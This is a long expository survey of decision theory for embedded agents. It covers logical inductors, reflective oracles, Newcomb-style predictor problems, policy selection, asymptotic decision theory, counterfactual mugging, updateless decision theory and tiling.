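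These results don't determine whether two prisoners cooperate. The theorem shows that the players reach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but not which one. Cooperating until someone defects is an equilibrium if both players are patient enough, and so is always defecting. If they care almost only about points in the current round, always defecting is the only equilibrium.

Reflective oracles are fairly plausible because some are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at an answer so that the guesses converge on the right one, although nobody can tell how close they are. The assumption that all players consult the same oracle is harder to defend. The authors call it critical but find it hard to see what would justify it. They think it makes more sense for an agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

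Appel's bounded oracle induction combines the two approaches by rebuilding logical induction around a reflective oracle for programs with limited running time. The market picks a trader at random, favouring short programs, and takes a claim about the world from it. The market then outputs its own probabilities conditional on that claim, but ignores the claim if the trader may have overspent its budget. The market's probabilities are therefore defined in terms of themselves, and the oracle supplies values that are consistent.

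Buying shares can be restated as a simpler bet, in which the trader and the market each spread one dollar over the possible worlds. The trader's payout in dollars is the amount it put on the true world divided by the amount the market put there. Suppose the market's probability for φ is 25%, and a trader spreads its dollar over the worlds where φ is true, in the same proportions as the market. It gets $4 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, the same as if it had bought four shares of φ at 25 cents each.

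Appel showed that no trader within the time limit can exploit this market. Whether it has all the good properties of a logical inductor depends on a conjecture about two of the traders in the original proofs. The construction shows how closely the two ideas are related, but it covers only forecasts, so agents that used it would still need a rule for choosing actions.

### Agents that may be playing a copy

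Meulemans and colleagues instead use an *embedded Bayesian agent*, whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent's own strategy and everyone else's. The agent is uncertain which strategy it is following, so its own move can be evidence about the others. It then chooses using evidential decision theory.

Their main example uses the payoffs above, in a repeated game where each player cares only about the current round. Each agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is an identical copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's strategy is an independent draw from some pool. They are in fact copies, but they don't know it. Let m be the share of the pool, weighted by prior probability, that would have produced the moves so far. A copy explains a matching record with one draw from the pool, and two independent agents need two. The probability that the other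 is a copy is therefore

α / (α + (1 − α) × m),

and it grows as m shrinks. The agent cooperates when this exceeds one half, which is the same as α > m / (1 + m). It is also the threshold for the opponent who foresaw a share s of the agent's moves, since in both cases the agent needs more than an even chance that its move will be matched.

Suppose α is 5%, and that m halves with each early round of mutual defection. After four rounds m is about 6%, the probability of a copy is 46%, and both agents still defect. After five rounds m is about 3%, the probability is 63%, and both cooperate from then on. But if 10% of the pool always defects when its opponent does, m never drops below 10% while both are defecting, so the agents never become confident enough that they face a copy to cooperate, and they defect forever.

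The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes about half as long to describe as a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. If an agent instead treats its own strategy as independent of the others', it behaves like Kalai and Lehrer's learners and ends up near a Nash equilibrium.

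For the general case, they prove convergence to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent acts optimally according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its move indicates, and these beliefs match everything that happens. The theorem again requires a grain of truth, and each agent must give every move some probability. They supply the grain of truth for a class that includes all computable universes by proving that a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor exists, as an alternative to reflective oracles.

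Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium of this kind, although it can't be a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who considers defecting assumes that this wouldn't change what the other player does. An embedded agent may instead believe that if it defected, the other player would turn out to have defected too.

Two agents who both believe this will cooperate and never see evidence against it. The belief is true if they are copies. Otherwise, either of them could defect and get 3, but neither ever finds out. This untested belief earns both agents an extra point a day, whereas the one about the ten-dollar bill cost its agent money. Exploration would destroy the belief between separate agents, because a single unforeseen defection would earn the defector more than cooperating, and from there the game would go the way Garrabrant described.

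## A predictor weaker than the agent

*Agent simulates predictor* is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's program, see the prediction, and so learn what is in the big box before it chooses. This knowledge costs the agent most of the money, even though it looks like an advantage. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an essay on proof-based agents, traces the problem to Gary Drescher and credits Slepnev with a formal model.

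A weak predictor can be right about a strong agent because it doesn't have to repeat the agent's whole computation. A beginner can be sure that a chess champion will beat him without foreseeing a single move. In the formal model, the agent searches proofs in Peano arithmetic without limit, while the predictor searches only short proofs but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor can then reason as follows:

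1. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it can prove what the prediction is.
2. If the big box holds $1,000,000, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and two-boxes.
3. If the big box is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, finds nothing better, and two-boxes.
4. So the agent two-boxes either way, and the big box should stay empty.

The agent gets $1,000. With the two proof systems swapped, the agent one-boxes and gets $1 million, because it can then prove that it one-boxes exactly when the predictor's system proves that it does.

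One commenter thought the losing agent might be right to two-box, since it can't prove the predictor's logic is consistent. He still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing rather than a million.

For logical inductors, computing power and strength of axioms are roughly equivalent, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems. The weak predictor can therefore be an earlier state of the agent's own market, P_g(n), where g(n) is smaller than n.

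### Knowing what is in the box

With the payoffs used before, the utility on day n is

U_n = 10 × P_g(n)(A_n = 1) + I(A_n = 2),

where 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. (The published versions use a million and a thousand dollars.) Write q for the predictor's price, P_g(n)(A_n = 1). By the time LIEDT chooses, its market has run well past day g(n), so it can know q exactly. One-boxing yields 10q and two-boxing yields 10q + 1.

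As with the predictor that shared the agent's market, two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing at every value of q, so LIEDT two-boxes and the early market learns to predict this. If the agent explores on 1% of days and one-boxes on half of those, q settles at 0.005. The agent then gets just over 1 a day, while a reliable one-boxer would get 10.

The exploration days don't correct this, because the predictor has no time to compute whether the agent is exploring. When the agent one-boxes as an experiment, q is still 0.005 and the experiment earns 0.05. Exploring more often raises q but doesn't change which action earns more. At a rate of 20%, q is 0.10, and two-boxing earns 2 while one-boxing earns 1. *Predictable Exploration*, an essay by Demski, explains that such experiments show only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know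 what happens when it takes the action predictably.

### Experiments that the predictor can see

One remedy is to use a predictor that can anticipate the experiments. But if the agent's own market can anticipate them too, it can predict which action the agent will take, and the expectations for the other actions again depend on dividing by a probability near zero.

*Early exploration* gets the experiments from an early state of the market. In *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018), the agent decides at an early stage k whether it will explore on day n. The predictor has time to compute this decision. If the late market gives an action a probability below some small number, the agent doesn't use the late conditional expectation for that action. It uses

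E_k(U_n | A_n = a and the agent is exploring)

instead. When the agent explores by two-boxing, the predictor foresees it and leaves the big box empty, so the early market values two-boxing at 1. One-boxing is worth 10. The agent therefore one-boxes, as the predictor expects.

The borrowed estimate leaves out everything the market has learned since stage k. Suppose two-boxing earns an extra 10 on about half of all days. The agent knows whether today is such a day by the time it chooses, but neither the early market nor the predictor has this information. If the agent two-boxes only on bonus days, the predictor gives one-boxing a probability of one half, so the big box is worth 5 on average. The agent's total still averages 10.5, which is better than always one-boxing.

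On a day without a bonus, one-boxing therefore yields 5. But the early estimate for two-boxing is 1 + 5 = 6, because it includes half a bonus, so the agent two-boxes even though it knows there is no bonus. Separate early estimates for the two kinds of day would solve this, since the information about which kind today is is available to the late market. The agent would then compare 5 for one-boxing with 1 for two-boxing on a day without a bonus, and 10 with 16 on a day with one.

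In this example it is obvious which piece of late knowledge to use. In general the agent must use its late knowledge without also using its knowledge that it isn't exploring. The essay tried to automate this separation with a method like those statisticians use to publish data without revealing facts about individuals. Its author later added a warning that the article has major flaws, and that the choice of which facts to include was "doing a lot of work". *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, another 2018 essay, concedes that the later stages of the inductor have learned that the agent won't take the other actions, which brings back the original problem.

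### Deciding early how to use later beliefs

Demski's alternative is to make the main decision early and leave only its execution until late. *Policy selection*, which he set out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017), uses a function f that grows much more slowly than n, such as the logarithm. A policy is a program that takes the late market P_n as input and outputs an action. On day n, with m = f(n), the agent does the following:

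1. It runs its market to P_m.
2. For each policy p on a list, it computes E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and the agent uses p on day x), and picks the policy with the highest value. If it is exploring, it picks a policy at random.
3. It runs the market on to P_n, feeds P_n to the chosen policy, and takes the resulting action.

The early market evaluates policies for an unknown day x because n may be too large for it to reason about. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, then on day 1,000,000, f(n) is 19. P_19 therefore evaluates policies for "a day x with f(x) = 19", which could be any day from 524,288 to 1,048,575. The policy can use the actual n later.

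The list of policies grows so that it eventually includes the best one. It must grow slowly, or the agent would tend to pick whichever policy the market overrates most. Slow growth gives traders time to bet against the top-rated policies and bring their prices down.

Suppose the predictor has time to compute P_1000 on day 1,000,000. The agent uses its early market, P_19, to compare three policies. "Always one-box" is worth 10, and "always two-box" is worth 1. "Do what LIEDT would do with the latest beliefs" is also worth 1, because the predictor knows that LIEDT two-boxes. The agent picks "always one-box". The predictor can compute P_19, so it can reproduce this choice, and it fills the box. The agent then runs its market to day 1,000,000 and learns that the box is full and that two-boxing would yield 11. Its policy doesn't depend on this information, so it still one-boxes and gets 10.

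The early market can learn these values from experiments because P_19 can't predict when the agent will explore, but P_1000 can. The predictor responds to each experimental policy as it would to a settled one.

Both markets are right about the consequences. Two-boxing with a full box yields 11, and a policy of two-boxing yields 1. Demski infers that there is a series of accounts of what would happen if the agent acted differently, one for each level of computing power, rather than a single correct account. Some of the early accounts have most of the properties people want from a counterfactual.

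The agent also adapts to other weak predictors. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the best policy is to one-box slightly more than 95% of the time. An agent that one-boxes 96% of the time earns 10 + 0.04 = 10.04 on average. If the box's contents are instead proportional to the probability r of one-boxing, the agent earns 10r + (1 − r) = 1 + 9r on average, so it does best to one-box every time.

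A proof-based agent can't easily do the same by stopping its search early. It would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's reasoning is sound. In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski argued that probably no proof length meets both requirements, because of a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor without such a check, so he thought a suitable stopping point quite likely exists for it.

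### What policy selection solves

Demski claims success on most of the standard problems, though some of his arguments are only sketches. (Counterfactual mugging asks an agent to pay after a coin flip has gone against it.)

| Problem | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Five or ten dollars | Takes the ten | Exploration tests every policy |
| Agent simulates predictor | One-boxes | f(n) is small enough compared with g(n) |
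| XOR Blackmail | Refuses to pay | Paying never changes the rate of disasters |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pays | The early market can't compute the coin |
| Planting flowers | Plants them | The early market doesn't know that the agent exists |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Plausibly cooperates | No proof |
| Troll Bridge | Refuses to cross | No choice of f helps |

In the flower problem, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. Once it knows that it exists, planting only makes it worse off. If it decides using an early market whose prices don't yet reflect its existence, it compares existing and planting with not existing at all, and chooses to plant. This fails if the designer gives the deductive process axioms or observations that let the early prices reflect the agent's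 existence.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski suggests a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. Exploring over single moves would not help here, since an opponent who foresees that the agent will cooperate can defect, whereas a policy can make cooperation depend on what the agent expects the opponent to do. With the payoffs used before and a margin of 5 percentage points, an opponent who cooperates with probability q earns 1.1 + q as long as q is at most 0.95, so it earns 1.10 by always defecting and 2.05 by cooperating 95% of the time. Two NicerBots raise each other's probability of cooperating until both cooperate for certain, though either one would earn slightly more by stopping at 95%.

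But LIEDT and LICDT defect against NicerBot because they treat its forecast as settled. A shrewder opponent could also defect until the agent adopted an even more generous policy. Demski later concluded in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that choosing policies updatelessly does not solve coordination between agents without further conceptual breakthroughs.

Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge because the Löbian argument against crossing works on the early market too. Once that market has the proof, the agent selects a policy of staying. A slower f delays this but doesn't prevent it, as long as f keeps growing. Demski attributes the idea mainly to Eisenstat and says he had not checked the proof in detail. Christiano raised his doubts about Löb's theorem in response to this sketch.

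It is also unclear whether an agent of this kind would want to replace itself. Demski thinks some consistency result is likely if a single policy governs a whole series of decisions. But the policy would then be fixed from the start, so the agent couldn't keep thinking about which one to use.

### How early is early enough?

All the successes depend on f, which sets how long the early market runs. If it runs for too long, it learns what the predictor has done, and its prices give the agent no reason to choose a one-boxing policy. If it runs for too short a time, its prices still mostly reflect which traders started out rich.

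With the base-2 logarithm, the early market doesn't reach 1,000 days old until day 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Until then, the agent makes its most important choices using a market younger than that. With the square root, the market reaches that age on day 1,000,000. But on that day the agent two-boxes if its predictor has run for only 500 days, because P_1000 can already compute the prediction. Every f fails against a weak enough predictor, and a slower-growing f delays good decisions on all problems. Demski gives no rule for choosing f and calls the method "just a dirty trick", although he knew of no other that solved so many problems at once.

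The commenters mostly questioned this point. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for such problems at the beginning and deciding immediately what to do about each. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise them. Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't use P_f(f(n)) to decide how to use P_f(n), and then use P_f(n) to decide how to act on P_n. On day 1,000,000, a market run for four days would then determine how the agent used one run for 19 days.

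Demski replied that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give up control to entities that we think don't exist, while one that takes too much into account may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does. Another commenter, Martín Soto, thought that extra levels can help in particular cases but don't remove the trade-off, because "too early" just means the market hasn't learned enough and "too late" means it has learned too much. He argued that nobody can find the right point in general without already knowing which information the agent should use.

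Christiano asked how policy selection differs from UDT2, an informal version of updateless decision theory, and whether it gets any problem right that UDT2 gets wrong. Demski didn't think it did. He said policy selection differs in having a precise definition and in being only "mostly updateless", with f determining how updateless it is.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), from late 2016, solves the agent-simulates-predictor problem without an early market or exploration. It uses an *embedder*, a function that places a strategy in the decision problem and returns the utility. In the correct embedder for this problem, the predictor forecasts whichever strategy the embedder is given. The embedder returns 10 for "always one-box" and 1 for "always two-box", so an agent that copies the best strategy one-boxes.

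The agent must also learn which embedder describes its situation. Appel's *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes two steps. The agent first applies a "reality filter", which keeps an embedder only if it returns about the right utility when the agent itself is the input. The agent then optimistically uses the remaining embedder that predicts the highest utility. If an embedder treats the big box as always full, it predicts 11 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes, receives 1, and filters out that embedder.

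Optimism can go wrong when the list of embedders is infinite. For every number N, there could be an embedder in which a button gives an electric shock on each of the first N presses and a reward on every press after that. However often the agent has been shocked, there is still an embedder in which the next press gives a reward, so the agent keeps pressing. One reader suggested penalising more complicated embedders.

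Demski's main criticism, in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, concerns the game of Chicken. One possible embedder, the "spoofer", models the opponent as an ADT agent that believes it faces whatever strategy the first agent tries out. The spoofer predicts a high payoff for always going straight, because an ADT agent facing a driver who never swerves would learn to swerve. It seems to pass the reality filter because it describes the real game correctly when ADT itself is the input. The agent uses it because it also predicts a higher payoff than the other embedders do. But the opponent reasons in the same way, so both go straight and crash.

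The agent succeeds with the predictor because of the same assumption, that it can get what other strategies get just by switching to them. Demski considered this assumption as an explanation for the crash but settled on another, that the filter tests embedders on the wrong strategy. He thought it should test them on the strategy the agent ends up using, which would eliminate the spoofer because the promised reward never arrives. He suspected that this change would turn ADT into something like LIEDT, which two-boxes.

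Appel argued that ADT doesn't crash after all. If it kept going straight, the spoofer would keep predicting that the opponent will swerve, the market would receive evidence of repeated crashes, and the filter would remove the spoofer. One of ADT's inventors then described an amended spoofer that seems to survive the filter because it treats ADT differently from a simpler program that also always goes straight. The original theory rules out that distinction by requiring embedders to be continuous. The two agreed that the result may depend on whether ADT is allowed to consider discontinuous embedders.

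Appel also found an error in a proof that ADT does at least as well as every strategy on its list. Suppose the agent earns 1 for making the same move as its opponent, and the embedder gives both players the same strategy. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1. The agent rates them equally and mixes them evenly, so the players match only half the time and the agent earns 0.5 on average. The inventor accepted that the proof was wrong. Appel restated the claim as a conjecture for a narrower class of problems, but could neither prove nor refute it.

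### Is it only a matter of repetition?

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy thinks this line of work starts from a mistake. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that one can't separate making a decision from learning the model behind it. An agent in Newcomb's problem has to learn somehow that the predictor is accurate. If the game is repeated so that the agent can learn this, any standard reinforcement learner (a program that learns from its rewards) comes to one-box, because one-boxing is followed by more money.

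Kosoy handles harder cases with incomplete models, which describe only some parts of the world. The agent acts on the model that guarantees it the highest payoff. In a version of XOR Blackmail where a disaster that costs 2 strikes on 1% of days, one model specifies only that disasters strike at that rate whatever the agent does. It guarantees an average of −0.02 to an agent that refuses to pay. In another model, paying prevents the disaster. Experience never contradicts this model, but it leaves open whether a letter will come, so it guarantees no better than −2. The agent therefore acts on the first model and refuses to pay.

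Demski agreed that decision theory shouldn't ignore learning, but asked about a predictor much slower than the agent. If the agent settles on one-boxing, a model in which its choice doesn't affect the prediction looks attractive, because it gives two-boxing a payoff of 11. If the agent settles on two-boxing, a model in which it controls the prediction gives one-boxing a payoff of 10. The agent might never settle, and Demski saw a similarity to the failures of ADT.

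Kosoy's answer depended on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough fills the box, and will one-box. If it only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will two-box, but she wasn't convinced that this case is a fair test. She recalled joking about a "predictor" consisting of one line of code, "defect", with a comment claiming that it defects because it knows the agent will. Demski accepted that an agent should ignore a predictor that weak.

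He then tried to show that repetition isn't enough even when the predictor learns. In his example, the predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed at their last meeting, and meetings are so far apart that the agent values a reward at the next one at only 5% of a reward now. By one-boxing, the agent gives up 1 today to get 10 at the next meeting, which it values at only 0.5 now. So it two-boxes at every meeting and keeps getting 1, although it would have preferred to be a predictable one-boxer.

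Kosoy saw no mistake in this, since an agent that cares so little about the future should take the money now. Demski replied that impatience doesn't explain the loss if both sides can think before the first meeting. A predictor that has studied the agent's code could then fill the first box for a reliable one-boxer, and the agent would get 10 immediately. The same goes for an agent that expects to meet only one more predictor, because the predictor can foresee that the agent will have no later rewards to protect.

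Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. It might learn this by meeting many predictors in turn, but then it would again learn that one-boxing fills boxes. Demski believes an agent can get this experience by thinking, because a logical inductor learns from smaller versions of a problem without encountering them in the world. He had developed the idea in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018), where "logical time" concerns which computations can take account of which others. An agent that has practised on small cases could notice that deciding early helps when a slower program is predicting it, and commit before it has finished thinking.

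Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and described how her own kind of learner could do it. In her setup, the predictor simulates the agent successfully unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to follow. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that the box will be full if it runs no such programs and one-boxes. It then gets the 10 by not doing the computation that would have revealed the prediction. They did not agree on whether an agent should have to solve the version in which the predictor never responds to experience.

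## Counterfactual mugging: when the agent already knows the answer

Kosoy's learner fills the box by leaving a computation undone, which an agent that already knows the answer can't do. In 2009, Nesov described a problem about such an agent, called *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows these rules, the coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the $10.

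Paying now costs $10 and brings nothing in return. An agent that updates on what it sees compares −10 with 0 and refuses, whether it reasons evidentially or causally. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying was worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Demski and colleagues compare the agent that pays to a utilitarian who adds up the welfare of its own possible selves. The self that saw heads gives up $10 so that the self that would have seen tails gets $100.

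A digit of pi can replace the coin. The predictor asks for money if the trillionth digit is even and pays out if it is odd. If the agent has already computed the digit and found that it is even, it knows that the profitable outcome was never possible, which makes paying look stranger still.

### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant called this kind of problem the second major obstacle for agents built on logical inductors, after the unobservable results of untaken actions. In his version, each day has a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's market P_n knows the bit by the time the agent chooses between the 5 and the 10. The predictor has its own market Q_n, which is far more powerful but learns each bit only much later, so it treats today's bit as a fair coin. It also knows exactly what the agent would do given either value. The utility is

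U_n = (A_n + b_n × 100 × Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

The agent gets a little more for taking the 10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large bonus, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. There are four policies:

| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
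| Take the 5 if b = 0, the 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the 10 if b = 0, the 5 if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

LIEDT with exploration ends up almost always taking the 10. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, and the 10 yields 0.005 more than the 5. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0. Garrabrant assumes the agent can't control that, so the 10 again yields 0.005 more. Experiments confirm both comparisons, as long as exploring when the bit is 1 isn't evidence that the agent would also have explored if it were 0.

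This agent earns less than a fifth of what the best policy earns, even though it passes all three tests of sane beliefs. Its market correctly predicts that the agent will take the 10, that the predictor expects this, and how much taking the 5 would have earned that day.

The agent would do better if it had to choose before learning the bit. Taking the 5 would then earn it 0.055 on average, and taking the 10 only 0.010. Because the predictor can foresee exploration, the agent would earn the bonus whenever it tried the 5 and the bit turned out to be 1, and so it would learn to take the 5.

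Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. A person who declines to answer questions only when she has a secret gives the secret away by declining. To protect herself, she must sometimes decline when she has nothing to hide, even though this hurts her socially. He says poker is all about this, because what a player can gain with one hand depends on what others think she would do with another.

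### Choosing by the prior

For a Bayesian agent, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, solves the problem. The agent keeps its prior p, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. In the first version, UDT 1.0, it responds to an observation o with the action a that has the highest value of

E_p(U | the agent's policy responds to o with a).

The agent uses its observation o to look up its response, but doesn't condition on having seen o. In the coin problem, it therefore compares a value of 45 for paying with 0 for refusing, and pays.

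UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability r, red is worth 5r and green 10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds. UDT 1.1, Dai's 2010 revision, compares whole policies instead and presses green twice. In Garrabrant's problem, UDT 1.1 would compare the four rows of the table and choose the third.

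Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, notes that in normal problems an agent behaves the same way whether it chooses a policy in advance or updates first and then chooses an action. The two methods can lead to different behavior when the payoff depends on what the agent would do after an observation it doesn't receive.

A Bayesian's later beliefs are its prior conditioned on the evidence, so it can always return to the prior. In a logical inductor, P_1000 isn't P_1 conditioned on 999 days of theorems, because money has moved between the traders and they have had longer to compute. P_1 also isn't worth returning to, so policy selection uses a somewhat later market.

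### Universal inductors

An inductor would have a usable prior if everything it learned entered by conditioning. *Universal Inductors*, an essay from soon after the logical induction paper, describes one. A universal inductor is a sequence of probability distributions P_n over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, with two properties:

- A program can compute the probability that P_n gives to any finite opening of the string.
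- If the kth bit stands for the truth of the kth basic sentence, the prices form a logical inductor whose deductive process never lists anything.

Conditioning P_n on the theorems that arithmetic's deductive process has listed by day n gives an inductor for Peano arithmetic, and conditioning on the theorems of set theory gives one for set theory. The essay states both facts without proof.

An agent could then ignore the theorems when choosing a policy and use them only to carry it out. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes such an agent. Each policy assigns an action to every list of theorems that the agent's prover might produce. The agent computes the expected utility of each policy from the unconditioned P_n, picks the best one, and applies it to the theorems it has proved.

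The agent still refuses to pay when the coin is a digit of pi. Without the theorems, the inductor is unsure which axioms hold, but a powerful one is still confident about the digits. A short program can print them, and a universal inductor gives more weight to strings that short programs print. A string that matches pi for a long time and then differs needs a longer program, because the program has to specify the change. If that takes 20 extra bits and each bit halves the weight, the string with the wrong digit gets about a millionth of the weight of the right one. The chance of $100 is then worth about a hundredth of a cent, against a nearly certain loss of $10.

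The essay's lesson is that uncertainty about which theory is true can't substitute for uncertainty about a computation's output. One commenter defended the earlier interest in whole theories, arguing that asking what an imaginary halting oracle would output had been a useful analogy for asking what a long computation would output, even if it was time to move on.

### Averaging over many problems

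Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* replaces the prior with a long sequence of similar problems. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 when a digit of pi is even and offers $10,000 when it is odd, and uses a new digit each time. About half the digits are even, so a strategy of always paying averages

(−$100 + $10,000) / 2 = $4,950

per problem, compared with nothing for refusing. These averages stay the same when the agent learns today's digit.

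The agent has a finite list of strategies and a tolerance ε. For each strategy, it computes the average utility it would have earned so far by following that strategy. It switches only when another strategy's average exceeds that of its current strategy by more than ε. Demski proves that the agent's own average ends up within ε of the best on the list if every strategy's average converges to a limit and the effects of early mistakes vanish over time. If the averages are too hard to compute, a logical inductor can estimate them.

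The essay takes the counterfactuals as given by assuming a trusted logic that proves what the agent would have earned under each strategy. This assumes away Garrabrant's first obstacle to address the second. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that one early decision has permanent effects.

The sequence itself is the more troubling assumption. If it includes only the digits that turn out to be even, always paying averages −$100 and the agent refuses, although it faces exactly the same situation on each of those days as before. Demski writes that the sequence plays a role similar to the prior in UDT, and that he doesn't expect to find a universal one. He counts it in policy selection's favour that it needs no such sequence.

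A commenter on the essay described the averaging as artificial logical uncertainty. Demski accepted this, but thought the agent was more like someone pretending not to know which problem in the sequence she is facing than someone who has forgotten a fact.

### Asking an earlier self

Appel, writing as Diffractor (2024), tries in *UDT1.01* to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. It starts from the idea that deciding later is usually better. If tomorrow's computation will reveal which of two actions is worth 10 and which is worth nothing, choosing today yields 5 on average and waiting yields 10. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, logical inductors come to prefer waiting in the limit, under assumptions "which all the interesting philosophy is hiding within". One assumption is that acting now is worth no more than the agent's later self would estimate.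 This assumption fails when an opponent can see an early commitment but lacks the computing power to follow the agent's later reasoning, like the slow predictor in Newcomb's problem.

Appel's agent therefore defers to its past only for certain effects of an action:

- For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as a forecast that someone made earlier, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected to be affected.
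- For effects on outcomes that didn't occur, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which outcome would occur.

A further term corrects for cases in which the earlier self expected the later one to overlook the special power of early commitments. In Garrabrant's problem, the agent would consult its last state before it learned the bit, since any earlier state would have deferred to this better-informed one. The agent can still break the promise if the stakes turn out to be far higher than its past self supposed.

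The past self must have a belief about whatever the later self asks, which is hard to arrange with a logical inductor. On any day the market has prices for a limited number of sentences, while the number of questions like "what would this action do in that situation?" grows exponentially. Running the early market for longer when a question arrives might solve this, but the extra computation might also reveal the digit that is supposed to be unknown.

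In the fifth part of *UDT1.01*, Appel gives the agent thinking time proportional to the length of the question. Naming the trillionth digit of pi takes only a dozen or so symbols, and the agent can't compute the digit in the corresponding few seconds, so it pays. If the question is whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer at once and keeps its money. It also keeps its money if the predictor spends months spelling out "the billionth digit" as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, because the agent can compute the digit in the meantime.

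One reader objected that the difficulty of the computation is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether the agent can trust that the predictor hadn't done the computation beforehand and would really have paid. The problem does seem to require that trust, since a predictor that looks up the digit first could choose to make offers only when the digit is even. But an agent that trusts the predictor still needs some way to recover the uncertainty it had before it knew the digit.

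Appel also had to change how the market sets prices. In the standard algorithm, the price of any sentence can depend on all the others, so nobody can compute one price alone. Appel imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where sentences of length n are on floor n. Bets on a floor may depend only on prices on that floor or below, on the same day or earlier. A trader carries its money up from the ground floor, leaves some for bets on each floor, and collects its winnings at the bottom the next day. Any single price then requires only a finite calculation, so a later self can compute what price the day 100 market would have given a sentence that nobody priced on day 100.

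Appel couldn't get this inductor to work with the decision rule, reports getting lost in the technical details, and encourages others to try. The sequence was meant to have ten parts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its index listed only five in December 2025. Soto (2024), who worked on the same question with Demski, was more pessimistic in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, writing that, as far as they knew, a fully satisfactory implementation of updatelessness didn't look likely to exist.

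### Binding one's later self

On the evening before it learns the bit, Garrabrant's agent expects to take the 10 either way and earn 0.010. If it could force itself to take the 5 after a 0, it would expect to earn 0.0575. So it would give up as much as 0.0475 to bind its later self or replace its decision procedure. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability. He considers it a bad sign in any decision theory, and especially bad for anyone trying to understand what the theory will lead an agent to do.

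Some philosophers see no conflict here because they think evidential and causal decision theory concern the best action, while updateless decision theory concerns the best policy. Demski attributes views of this kind to Daniel Herrmann and William MacAskill, and argues against them in a later essay, *Coherent Care*. He holds that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. This argument is strong for the agent's designer, and for the agent itself before it learns the bit, but weaker for an agent that already knows the bit is 0 and cares only about what it will actually receive.

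Research on *tiling* is about when an agent would leave its decision procedure unchanged. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes a predecessor that can modify its successor, where the two are usually the same agent at different times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the question in 2013 for agents that act on proofs, and ran into what *Tiling Agents* calls the Löbian obstacle. To trust a successor with the same axioms, the predecessor would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents this.

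### Three tiling theorems

Probabilistic agents avoid this obstacle, which lets Demski and colleagues sketch tiling theorems for UDT. In their model, a policy assigns an action to each observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the policy to give a particular response to some observation. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the policy. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

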